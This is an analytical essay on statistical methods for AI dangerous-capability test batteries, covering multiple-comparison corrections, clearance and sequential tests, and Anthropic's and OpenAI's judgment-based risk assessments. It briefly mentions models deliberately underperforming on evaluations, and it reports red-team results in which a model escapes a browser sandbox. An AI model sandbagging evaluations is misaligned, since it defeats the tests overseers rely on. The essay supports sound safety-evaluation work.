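OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. OpenAI scored five tasks on five measures for both experts and students, which makes 50 comparisons. If its Bonferroni correction covered all 50, each needed a p-value of 0.001 or less to be significant. With GPT-4, experts gained an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point accuracy scale and students gained 0.25, but no difference was significant after the correction. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

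The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the study needed no correction because it had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. Walsh (2024) says the critics objected mainly to the correction. Marcus's argument is sound for total accuracy, because a single test of the total can detect a small effect that appears in most tasks when 50 separate tests would miss it. His argument is weaker for one task, in which 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with 1 of 25 without it. An exact test on those numbers gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.17, even with no correction. OpenAI itself warned that false negatives may be much more harmful than false positives in this kind of work, and that common statistical methods are designed to prevent false positives.

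In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory, with or without AI models. They did not correct the tests of four laboratory tasks for multiple comparisons because they thought it would be "overly conservative". This made little difference, since the result closest to significance, for growing cells, had an uncorrected p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 participants who attended regularly, however, the p-value for that task was 0.025, which is significant without a correction but not with a Bonferroni correction for four tasks.

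A bigger problem was that only 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it finished the core sequence of tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for 90 percent power, but later estimated that they had about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. A more lenient correction cannot make up for a study that collects too little information.

### Choosing alpha from the costs

Suppose that a domain is dangerous with probability q before testing, that a false alarm costs A, and that a missed danger costs M. If beta is the probability that the test misses a real danger, the expected cost of error is

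(1 − q) × A × alpha + q × M × beta.

*Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels* (2013) uses a formula of this kind to argue for choosing alpha by its consequences instead of fixing it at 0.05. Raising alpha lowers beta, and the best alpha minimizes the combined cost of the two kinds of error.

For a concrete case, let the test score follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0 if the model is safe and d if it is dangerous, and the tester raises an alarm when the score exceeds a cut-off c. A test with 80 percent power at the 0.05 level has d = 2.49. Setting the derivative of the expected cost to zero gives the best cut-off:

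c = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(1 − q)A / (qM)].

The table uses q = 0.1. Its last column is for a larger test, which has 95 percent power at the 0.05 level and needs about 75 percent more tasks.

| Cost of a miss | Best alpha | Chance of missing a danger | Share of alarms that are false | Best alpha for the larger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = A | 0.017 | 36% | 19% | 0.010 |
| M = 10A | 0.115 | 10% | 53% | 0.053 |
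| M = 100A | 0.39 | 1% | 78% | 0.18 |

In the smaller test, the conventional level of 0.05 is best when a miss is about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Bonferroni's level for 19 tests, 0.0026, is best only when a false alarm is about five times as bad as a miss, which is hard to believe when the danger is a biological weapon. Greenland and Hofman (2019) argue in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism* that Bonferroni's correction implies a particular judgment about how bad each kind of error is, and that it suits only cases where real effects are very rare and false positives are vastly worse than false negatives.

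The last column supports increasing power at least as much as it supports leniency. With the larger test and M = 10A, the best alpha is almost exactly the conventional one. A developer that can run more tasks therefore has less need for a lenient alpha.

At the other extreme, if a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best alpha for the smaller test is 0.94, and the developer should apply the safeguards at almost any score. Anyone who believes the ratio is that high therefore has a reason to apply the safeguards without testing rather than to use a lenient test.

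Nobody knows q, which weakens this argument because the best alpha depends on it. With M = 10A, the best alpha is 0.015 if q is 1 percent and 0.38 if q is 50 percent. Aisbett (2024), in *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels*, stresses how sensitive the best alpha is to such estimates and proposes testing at several levels at once, with a different decision for each outcome. In a battery, for example, an alarm at a lenient level could lead to more testing, and an alarm at a strict level could lead to new safeguards.

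The expected cost is less sensitive to the inputs than the best alpha is. With q = 0.1 and M = 10A, any alpha between 0.05 and 0.2 gives an expected cost at most about 21 percent above the minimum, while Bonferroni's level for 19 tests gives about three times the minimum. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) gives a worked example with the same pattern, where the best alpha is 0.275 but the weighted sum of errors changes little over a wide range of alphas. A rough estimate of the costs may therefore be enough to rule out the strictest corrections, even if it isn't enough to determine an exact level.

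### When the number of domains matters

The formula covers one domain. If each domain has its own safeguards, a false alarm in biology costs the same whether or not there is another in cybersecurity. The total expected cost is then the sum of the costs in each domain, and the developer minimizes it by minimizing each one separately. The number of domains doesn't enter the calculation, so the best cut-off for biology is the same whether the battery covers two domains or twenty.

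Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, made a similar argument to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about its draft rules for drug trials. They wanted the agency to work out which decision each test informs before asking for a correction. If the question is whether to approve a drug for women, the result for men neither justifies nor prevents approval. They also pointed out that the chance of at least one false positive across everything the FDA decides is close to 100 percent, so if the agency tried to control that chance, it would almost never approve a new treatment.

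If any single alarm halts the whole release, the expected loss is no longer a sum of separate terms for each test, because a second false alarm adds nothing to the loss from the first. Suppose there are ten independent tests with 80 percent power at the 0.05 level. A needless halt carries a loss of A, and releasing a model that is dangerous in any domain carries a loss of 10A. If there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous, and then in exactly one domain, the best alpha for each test is 0.024, down from 0.115 for a single domain. This correction is much milder than Bonferroni's, which sets alpha at 0.005.

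Adding domains can also call for a more lenient level. If each of the ten domains has its own independent 10 percent chance of being dangerous, the model has a 65 percent chance of being dangerous somewhere, and the best alpha rises to 0.21. Whether the best alpha rises or falls depends on whether the added domains bring additional danger or only more places to look for the same danger.

In actual policies, the losses from false alarms probably add up across tests in some cases but not in others. They roughly add up at OpenAI's High level, because safeguards against misuse in biology can be largely separate from those in cybersecurity, but not at the Critical level, where one alarm can halt development.

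Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, give another reason to correct: to stop researchers from running many tests in the hope of a lucky result. In their model, a Bonferroni correction is right if the cost of a study does not depend on the number of hypotheses, and no correction is right if the cost is proportional to that number. Using data on the cost of clinical trials, they calculate that a significance level of 5 percent for one test should fall to 3.2 percent for two and 2.6 percent for three, but never below 1.4 percent. This reason matters little for alarm tests, because a developer gains nothing from a false alarm about its own model. It is much stronger for clearance tests, where a lucky result lets the developer release the model.

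### Which claims need a correction

A developer could also defend uncorrected tests on logical grounds. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, holds that the error rate applies to the claim the researcher reports. If the claim is "this model is dangerous in biology", only one test could wrongly support it, so its error rate is alpha however many other domains the researcher tested. A correction is needed only for the claim that the model is dangerous in at least one domain, since any of the tests could wrongly support that.

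Goeman (2022), in *Review of "When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing"*, criticizes an earlier version of this argument. He points out that an uncorrected test would let a researcher claim that the model is dangerous in biology, but not that it is dangerous in at least one domain, although the second claim follows from the first. Closed testing avoids this inconsistency. Goeman also denies that the familywise error rate matters only to someone who asks whether every null hypothesis is true, because with 20 tests and two real effects, uncorrected testing still produces at least one false claim 60 percent of the time.

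Goeman allows that uncorrected tests might be defensible if the researcher presents all the results side by side with equal emphasis. A system card that lists every score comes close to meeting this condition. The condition is not met when a headline features the one domain that raised an alarm, or when a policy responds to whichever domain raises one, because the test results then determine which domain gets attention.

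### Alarms that people ignore, and levels chosen too late

Lenient alpha levels can make staff trust alarms less. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) discusses product experiments at Spotify, where staff who notice frequent false positives begin to discount the results and spend time checking them in other ways. With ten independent tests at an alpha of 0.115, a model at the edge of safety in every domain would set off at least one false alarm about 70 percent of the time. At 0.39, it would almost always do so. The cost formula leaves out this loss of trust because it assumes that someone acts on every alarm. If staff come to ignore half of them, the developer misses at least half of the dangers and still acts needlessly on the false alarms that staff take seriously.

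This problem would be smaller if an alarm at the lenient level led only to a second test on fresh tasks, and only an alarm on that second test, at a stricter level, led to a halt. The loss A from a first-stage false alarm would then be small, and a small A is what justified the high alpha. Greenland and Hofman similarly describe screening as a decision about which leads to follow up, but they warn that a large search with no formal adjustment can mislead badly.

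The tester must also fix the level in advance. Suppose a domain has an alarm p-value of 0.09, and the tester then decides that the danger is serious enough for an alpha of 0.115. If the tester would have gone as high as 0.39 to catch a more worrying result, the real chance of a false alarm is 0.39, whatever level the tester reports. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* states that probability "is meaningless if not defined in terms of a particular analytic context".

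The same freedom helps a developer that would rather not find a danger. If it reports both raw and corrected p-values, as Vaccaro and colleagues advise, it can act on whichever set it prefers unless it has already said which one will trigger a response. They also ask for preregistration, and suggest that national AI safety institutes host the study plans confidentially because a plan can reveal dangerous methods.

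### The false discovery rate as a middle course

A developer might accept some false alarms as long as most alarms are real. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of rejections that are false positives, counted as zero when there are no rejections. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) controls this rate in a study of language models, arguing that it is less conservative than familywise control and suits exploratory work.

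The usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, is the rule that Simes suggested for exploratory work. In the earlier four-domain example, the third-smallest p-value, 0.026, is below the rule's threshold of 3 × 0.05/4 = 0.0375, so the rule flags biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Hommel's procedure flagged only biology and cybersecurity.

If a model is safe in every domain, every alarm is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of at least one false alarm, and the method offers the same protection as familywise control. It becomes more lenient only as the number of real dangers grows. The method needs tests that are independent or positively related, according to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026). A variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence but is much more conservative.

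Schultzberg argues against controlling the false discovery rate where real effects are few and each false positive leads to a specific, damaging mistake. A battery of 19 tests fits that description better than a genetic study with thousands. But he also says that strict control makes sense when false positives are much worse than missed effects, and here a missed danger is probably worse than a false alarm. By the earlier calculation, a developer who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm should accept that about half of its alarms will be false. A false discovery rate of 5 percent is far stricter than that, so the developer would still have to choose the rate based on how bad each kind of error is.

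Under false discovery rate control, obvious dangers can also loosen the standard for doubtful ones. If two evaluations have alarm p-values of 0.038 and 0.90, the Benjamini–Hochberg rule compares the first with 0.025 and flags neither. If three older evaluations that the model clearly fails are added, with p-values near zero, the rule compares 0.038 with 0.04 and flags it, although the evidence in that domain has not changed. Hommel's procedure still compares it with 0.025 and does not flag it. An evaluator that wanted more alarms could therefore use false discovery rate control and add tests the model is sure to fail.

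## The case for making safety the claim to be proved in every domain

A developer that raises alpha from 0.05 to 0.115 will miss fewer dangers, but it still presumes that the model is safe, so it can pass a dangerous model by running too few tasks to detect the danger. Clearance tests put the burden of proof on the claim of safety. The developer then has to combine ten or twenty of these tests into one verdict. If that verdict is "below the threshold in every domain", each test can use the full 0.05 level with no correction for the number of tests.

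### The intersection-union test

The null hypothesis of an *intersection-union test* is that at least one of several component null hypotheses is true. The tester rejects it only if every component test rejects at the full level alpha. Roger Berger developed the method in 1982 for acceptance sampling, in which a buyer accepts a shipment only if it meets every quality standard. For a battery, the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous in at least one domain. The tester runs a clearance test in each domain and issues the all-pass certificate if the model clears all of them. This is equivalent to checking that the largest p-value in the battery is no greater than alpha.

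The error bound takes one step to prove. Suppose the certificate would be false, so the model is dangerous in some domain i. The tester can't clear every domain without clearing domain i, and the clearance test there wrongly does so with probability at most alpha. Therefore

P(false certificate) ≤ P(the test clears domain i) ≤ alpha.

The other tests do not appear in the bound, so it holds whether they are independent of test i, copies of it, or related to it in some way nobody understands. All the proof needs is that each clearance test is valid on its own. (A grader that misses successes would break that condition, whatever the method of combination.)

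The bound is also close to exact in the worst case. With four evaluations of 59 tasks each and a threshold of 5 percent, a model must fail every task in a domain to clear it. A model with a true success rate of exactly 5 percent in biology and zero in the other three domains always clears those three, so it gets a false certificate whenever it clears biology, which happens 4.8 percent of the time. If the tests are independent, a model with a true success rate of 5 percent in all four domains would get the certificate about once in 180,000 attempts.

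Each extra alarm test adds another chance of a false alarm, but an extra clearance test can only make a false certificate less likely, so the tester needs no correction for multiple clearance tests. Requiring proof of safety also changes how a developer might manipulate the battery. Under Hommel's procedure, adding evaluations that have little chance of raising an alarm can suppress an alarm from another test. Adding evaluations never helps a developer get an all-pass certificate, but leaving one out does, so the developer should still commit to the list in advance, and outsiders should look mainly for what is missing from it.

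### The same certificate from Hommel's procedure

Hommel's procedure works the same way on clearance p-values as on alarm p-values, except that a rejection clears a domain instead of flagging it. It clears every domain if and only if the largest p-value is at or below alpha, which is the same condition as in the intersection-union test.

Suppose first that the largest p-value is at or below alpha. Under Hommel's rule, a k qualifies only if the largest p-value exceeds alpha, because that is the last comparison for every k. So no k qualifies, h does not exist, and the procedure clears every domain. Now suppose that the largest p-value is above alpha. Then k = 1 qualifies, so h is at least 1 and the procedure clears only domains with p-values at or below alpha/h. That threshold is at most alpha, so the domain with the largest p-value does not clear.

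For the all-pass certificate, Hommel's procedure has the same power as the intersection-union test. So does Hochberg's, which starts by comparing the largest p-value with alpha. Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures have less. Suppose alpha is 0.05 and the clearance p-values are 0.030 in biology, 0.035 in cybersecurity, 0.040 in chemistry and 0.048 in autonomous AI research. Hommel's procedure clears all four domains. Bonferroni's clears none, because every p-value is above 0.0125. Holm's also clears none, because it first compares the smallest p-value with 0.0125 and stops there.

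A model that fails every task would get roughly these p-values on evaluations of 68, 65, 63 and 59 tasks, with a threshold of 5 percent. The developer would need at least 86 tasks in each domain to clear all four by Bonferroni's rule.

The certificate needs no correction for multiple testing, but a small change in one domain's result can remove all four clearances. If the p-value for AI research rises from 0.048 to 0.060, h becomes 4, the threshold falls to 0.0125, and Hommel's procedure clears none of the four domains, although the evidence in the other three is the same as before.

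### A certificate and a list of cleared domains

A developer that misses the certificate will probably want to report the domains that did clear. Dependence between the tests then matters, because Hommel's procedure limits the chance of any false clearance to alpha only if the Simes test is valid for the p-values. The certificate alone does not require this condition.

Two domains are enough to show the difference. Hommel's procedure clears both if both p-values are at or below 0.05, and otherwise clears a single domain if its p-value is at or below 0.025. Let the model be exactly at the threshold in both, and let the p-values depend on each other in an awkward way:

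- 2.5 percent of the time, the first p-value is at or below 0.025 and the second is above 0.05.
- 2.5 percent of the time, the reverse happens.
- 2.5 percent of the time, both p-values lie between 0.025 and 0.05.
- Otherwise, both are above 0.05.

Each p-value is at or below 0.05 exactly 5 percent of the time, as it should be. The certificate is false only in the third case, which has a probability of 2.5 percent. But the developer makes at least one false clearance in each of the first three cases, which together have a probability of 7.5 percent. Holm's procedure doesn't fix this if the developer can also issue the certificate at the full level, because with two domains that combination gives exactly the same clearances. The example is contrived, but it shows that the guarantee for the certificate does not automatically extend to the list.

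One way to have both is to test the domains in a fixed order, each at the full alpha, and stop at the first that fails to clear. This *fixed-sequence method* clears every domain exactly when every p-value is at or below alpha, so the certificate is no harder to get. It also controls the familywise error rate under any dependence, because any false clearance requires clearing the first domain in the order where the model is dangerous, and that has probability at most alpha.

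With p-values of 0.030 for biology, 0.035 for cybersecurity, 0.040 for chemistry and 0.060 for AI research, testing the domains in that order clears the first three, whereas Hommel's procedure cleared none. If AI research is tested first, no domain clears. The developer has to choose the order before seeing any results, and might sensibly start with the domains whose separate clearance matters most for the release.

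### Drug trials that must succeed on every endpoint

Medicine has a close precedent. In the FDA's nonbinding guidance to drug companies, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the outcomes by which a trial judges a drug are *co-primary endpoints* if the drug must succeed on all of them. A migraine drug, for instance, might have to increase both the share of patients free of pain two hours after a dose and the share free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light. A combination vaccine has to work against each of its target pathogens. The FDA asks for no correction for multiple testing in such trials because there is only one way to succeed. It does ask for one if success on any single endpoint is enough, as with a burn treatment that could succeed by either speeding healing or reducing scarring.

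Requiring success on every endpoint makes a trial less likely to succeed. If two independent endpoints each have 80 percent power, the chance of success on both is 64 percent. The FDA suggests powering each at about 90 percent and advises companies to think carefully before using more than two. A battery of dangerous-capability tests has many more than two, so its power to show a pass on every test can be much lower.

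Some people have proposed making up for the lost power by testing each co-primary endpoint at 0.06 or 0.07 instead of 0.05. The FDA calls this "not acceptable" because it could undermine the interpretation of the drug's effect on each essential aspect of the disease.

Niehaus and colleagues think this is too strict when the only decision is whether to approve the drug. If two independent tests each use a one-sided level of 0.025, a drug with no effect on either endpoint has a chance of 0.025 squared, or about 0.06 percent, of succeeding on both. The FDA could test each endpoint at 0.158, the square root of 0.025, and that chance would still be only 2.5 percent. Niehaus and colleagues add that the right adjustment depends on how the tests are related, and that researchers can often estimate this relationship from the data.

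But the adjustment also depends on which null hypotheses are true, which cannot be learned by estimating the correlation between tests. The 2.5 percent figure is for a drug that fails on both endpoints. If the drug works very well on one endpoint and not at all on the other, it will almost certainly pass the first test, and the chance of a mistaken approval will be close to 15.8 percent.

That case is realistic for AI models. OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra to be Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology and AI self-improvement. To get a joint level of 0.05 by this method, a developer testing three domains for Critical capabilities would test each at the cube root of 0.05, which is 0.368. A model exactly at the threshold in cybersecurity and far below it in the other two would then get a false certificate about 37 percent of the time. The FDA's refusal seems right for batteries, and this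 error rate seems a stronger reason for it than the one the FDA gives.

Drug companies can also avoid multiple tests by merging several outcomes into a composite endpoint, such as heart attack, stroke or death. The FDA warns that the combined result may not be a good guide to each component. Pooling the domains in a battery would be dangerous for the same reason. Suppose a developer combines ten domains of 100 tasks each and tests the overall success rate against a threshold of 5 percent. A model that succeeds on 20 percent of biology tasks and none in the other domains has an overall rate of 2 percent and would pass almost every time.

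Product experiments use the same logic. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides whether to release a change to its app. A change meant to increase music listening might have podcast listening as a "guardrail", a measure that must not fall by more than an agreed margin. Spotify presumes that each guardrail has fallen by that much and releases the change only if the tests reject this presumption for every guardrail. The tests need no correction to alpha, but the experiment needs more power. Schultzberg and colleagues warn that each standard correction, including Bonferroni's, Holm's and Hommel's, implies a particular decision rule and usually gives the wrong error rate when used with a different rule.

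Spotify also tests the same guardrails for evidence of harm. A developer could similarly run both an alarm test and a clearance test on each evaluation. Within one domain, the two tests need no correction for multiple testing. The model is either below the threshold or not, so only one of the two null hypotheses can be true, and only one of the tests can give a false positive.

### Several evaluations in one domain

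Each test can use the full alpha only if the developer requires every test to clear. OpenAI's battery for GPT-6 Astra had four current biology evaluations at the High level. A developer might clear biology if the model falls short on any one of them, reasoning that a novice weapon-maker needs all four skills. That rule creates four chances for a false clearance. If the model is exactly at the threshold on all four and the tests are independent, the chance of a false clearance in biology is 18.5 percent. The four tests would then need a correction among themselves, as the burn treatment's endpoints do, before the biology result could count toward the certificate.

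The opposite rule, under which the model must be cleared on every evaluation in the domain, needs no correction for multiple testing. A developer can also apply it when one evaluation has several defensible scores. Thompson, Forbes and colleagues (2023) address a similar problem, the choice of an average, in *Familial inference*. They use data on 83 mammal species to test whether animals spend as long asleep as awake. The difference is not significant in a test of the mean (p = 0.698) but is significant in a test of the median (p = 0.028). They propose rejecting the null hypothesis only if it fails for every plausible kind of average, so that researchers cannot choose the one that suits them.

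On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge evaluation, GPT-6 Astra scored 38 out of 60 when refusals were not counted as successes and 54 when they were, against a threshold of 80 percent. The domain would clear easily on the lower score but would not clear on the higher one, so it stays uncleared under the strict rule, which here amounts to counting refusals as successes. If two graders disagreed in both directions, the rule would require the domain to clear under each grader's scores separately.

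### Can the evaluation clear anyone?

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi argue that current practice readily produces evidence that a model can do something, but rarely rigorous evidence that it can't. They treat the problem as a clearance test, derive exact tests and power curves, and apply them to published evaluations. They find that several widely cited negative results are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

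*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the formulas for a model that fails all n tasks. The clearance p-value is (1 − p0)^n, and the one-sided upper confidence bound on the true success rate is 1 − alpha^(1/n). That bound is the lowest threshold an evaluation of n tasks could clear. The table gives this bound for evaluation sizes from the GPT-6 Astra battery, counting each task once as a success or a failure.

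| Tasks | An evaluation of this size | Lowest threshold it could clear |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | improving a small model | 22.1% |
| 22 | attacking software like OpenAI's own | 12.7% |
| 41 | fixing bugs from research experiments | 7.0% |
| 108 | ProtocolQA | 2.7% |
| 183 | SEC-bench Pro | 1.6% |
| 869 | ExploitGym | 0.3% |

Whether 12 tasks are too few depends on the claim. They might be enough to show that a model can't do a kind of work reliably. But if one success in twenty attempts would be enough to cause serious harm, failing all 12 tasks doesn't rule out that success rate. To rule out a rate of 1 percent, the developer would need at least 299 tasks, and for 0.1 percent at least 2,995.

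A cleverer analysis of the same number of tasks won't add much power. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares procedures that use at most n independent trials and have the same false-clearance rate at the threshold. It proves that, at every true rate below the threshold, none has more power than the simple test that counts successes and clears the model if there are few enough. For the comparison to be exact, the tester sometimes has to settle a borderline count by a random draw. More power has to come from more tasks, a higher threshold or a less strict alpha.

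Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive Bonferroni and Simes corrections for testing several capabilities at once. A developer needs such a correction, or another method such as the fixed sequence, to publish separate clearances. It can issue the all-pass certificate without a correction.

### Stopping early

Each agentic task can take hours, so a developer would like to stop testing once the answer is clear. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. They report that it gives the same guarantees with up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

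The tester compares two success rates, say the threshold of 5 percent and a clearly safe rate of 1 percent. After each task, the tester divides the probability of the results so far under the safe rate by their probability under the threshold rate. A failure multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and a success multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The tester clears the domain if the ratio reaches an upper boundary and stops without clearing it if the ratio falls to a lower one.

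Wald's usual upper boundary is (1 − beta)/alpha, which is 16 for 80 percent power and an alpha of 0.05. This approximation gives a false-clearance rate of about 5.4 percent here. An upper boundary of 1/alpha, or 20, guarantees a rate of at most 5 percent. With that boundary and Wald's lower boundary, beta/(1 − alpha) = 0.21, a model that never succeeds clears after 73 tasks. A success in either of the first two tasks ends the test without clearance, while a single later success raises the requirement to 113 tasks.

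A fixed test with at least 80 percent power at the safe rate needs 124 tasks and allows two successes. The sequential test uses 41 percent fewer tasks for a model that never succeeds. For a model with a true success rate of 1 percent, it uses about 98 tasks on average, which is 21 percent fewer, and both tests have power close to 88 percent. A developer sure that its model would never succeed could do better with a fixed test of 59 tasks, but the model would fail that test if it succeeded even once.

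The sequential test also has a weakness when the true rate is close to the threshold of 5 percent but still below it. If the true rate is above about 2.5 percent, the ratio tends to fall as the results come in, so the test will usually fail to clear a model at 3 or 4 percent, even if more tasks are allowed. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* shows that the fixed test's power, by contrast, approaches 100 percent for any true rate below the threshold as the number of tasks grows.

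Adding tasks to an ordinary test after a disappointing result raises the false-clearance rate. Suppose a tester checks the results after 59, 93 and 124 tasks, and clears the model the first time its number of successes is low enough to pass a fixed test of that size. Each check has a false-clearance rate just under 5 percent, but a model exactly at the threshold has a 9.3 percent chance of being cleared at one of the three. If a developer can extend an evaluation after seeing the score, it has to set the clearance boundaries to account for that option before testing starts.

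The all-pass certificate can use valid sequential tests, because its proof requires only that each domain's false-clearance rate be at most alpha. The developer can also stop the battery as soon as one domain fails, because the certificate can then no longer be issued.

### Room below the threshold

The threshold may need to be lower than the level at which a model becomes dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024) concludes that a system's inability to cause a catastrophe is a strong argument for its safety only if the developer shows a large margin of safety. Improvements made after release, such as better software for running the model as an agent, can give it abilities it lacked during testing.

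A clearance test can include such a margin by lowering p0. If the dangerous rate is 5 percent and the developer expects later improvements to at most double the model's success rate, it should test against 2.5 percent. The smallest evaluation that could clear the model then grows from 59 tasks to 119. Choosing the margin requires a judgment about future engineering, and results on the tasks provide little evidence for it.

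Even a generous margin works only while models lack dangerous capabilities. *Safety Cases* rates inability arguments as weak in scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of those capabilities. A developer of such a system would need a different argument for releasing it, based on its safeguards or its behavior.

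## The case for judging all the evidence instead of issuing a statistical certificate

Anthropic and OpenAI gather benchmark scores, expert trials, staff surveys and evidence about safeguards, and then judge all of it together. They do not decide by comparing a count of successes with a clearance boundary. People who defend this practice can accept the statistics of clearance tests, but they object that a certificate settles only a small part of what a developer has to decide.

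### What replaced fixed tests at Anthropic

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, paired each capability level with required safeguards. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

In October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance and began to require "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Like a clearance test, an affirmative case puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe, but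 it has no fixed error rate.

By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting that it had become harder to show that a model hadn't reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It rewrote the policy that month. Version 3.4, which took effect in July and was still current in December, keeps capability thresholds, described mostly in words. But Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed one, and that developers should instead make a strong argument that the risk is low.

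Anthropic makes its argument in a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the threats, the evidence about each model, the safeguards, whether the company thinks a model has crossed a threshold, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the argument depends heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, must also approve it.

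Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new policy. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the model's system card, notes that the company now puts less emphasis on "rule-in/rule-out" thresholds and more on overall risk. The model beat the best human performance on every task in Anthropic's automated AI-research suite, so Anthropic could no longer use those tasks to rule anything out. It still concluded that the model could not replace its researchers. It had traced recent gains to human work, and only one of 18 surveyed staff members thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

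### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI still assigns its models High and Critical levels, but it also does so by judgment. It classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if the model can attack many hardened systems through unknown flaws without human help, or can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. It cited several days of internal evaluations "in addition to expert assessments". In terms of clearance and alarm tests, Astra had failed to clear but had not yet triggered an alarm. OpenAI treated the failure to clear as reason enough to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and to extend monitoring to every use of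 the model as an agent, including training and evaluation.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) gives the evidence that changed "cannot rule out" to a Critical designation. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in its training data. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, all disclosed between June and August. On this version, Astra got its own code to run on the target much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

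A statistical summary would have added little here. If ExploitBench's 41 tasks are independent and count equally, a perfect score puts the true success rate above 93 percent with 95 percent confidence. But if Astra had memorized some of the answers, that is a success rate on familiar problems. It took expert judgment to recognize this, and to generalize from one browser and one operating system to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI gives no formula for that generalization, and writes that its investigation as a whole led to the conclusion.

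OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical designation. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, then judged that they reduced the risk of severe harm enough to proceed. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether 91.5 percent is enough depends on how often attackers can try again and how many attackers the monitoring catches. An all-pass certificate is irrelevant to the release decision because nobody was claiming that Astra lacked the capability.

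### A template for arguing that a model can't do something

For models that may really lack a dangerous ability, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and GovAI wrote a template for the argument. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* breaks down the claim that a model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk in three steps:

1. The developer divides the total risk into *risk models*, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, an AI system helps someone with technical skills but no security expertise find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then argues that only the easiest risk models need attention, since a system that can't manage those is very unlikely to manage harder ones.
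2. It represents each risk model with proxy tasks, in this case "capture-the-flag" exercises in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. Expert opinion or experiments with people must support the choice of tasks.
3. It chooses evaluations for those tasks and explains why they are sufficient, including why the model was not underperforming.

AISI considers this argument good for systems with low enough capabilities. It warns that confidence should fall as results approach a threshold, because doubts about the tasks, the threshold and deliberate underperformance then matter more. A developer whose results are close to a threshold needs further arguments, for instance about safeguards.

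A clearance test is part of the third step, and sampling error may be a small part of the total doubt. Suppose a reviewer sees a 10 percent chance that the developer chose the wrong risk models and a 10 percent chance that the proxy tasks are poor. Suppose the reviewer also loosely treats a clearance test at the 0.05 level as having a 5 percent chance of error. The chance that the argument fails could then be as high as 25 percent. A stricter test at the 0.01 level needs many more tasks and lowers that maximum only to 21 percent.

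AISI's warning also applies to the certificate. With enough tasks, a clearance test can pass a model whose success rate is 4 percent when the threshold is 5 percent. The result would be correct for those tasks, but a small error in the threshold or the choice of tasks could mean the model is dangerous despite passing. A margin below the threshold leaves some room for such errors.

### Why a single number might mislead

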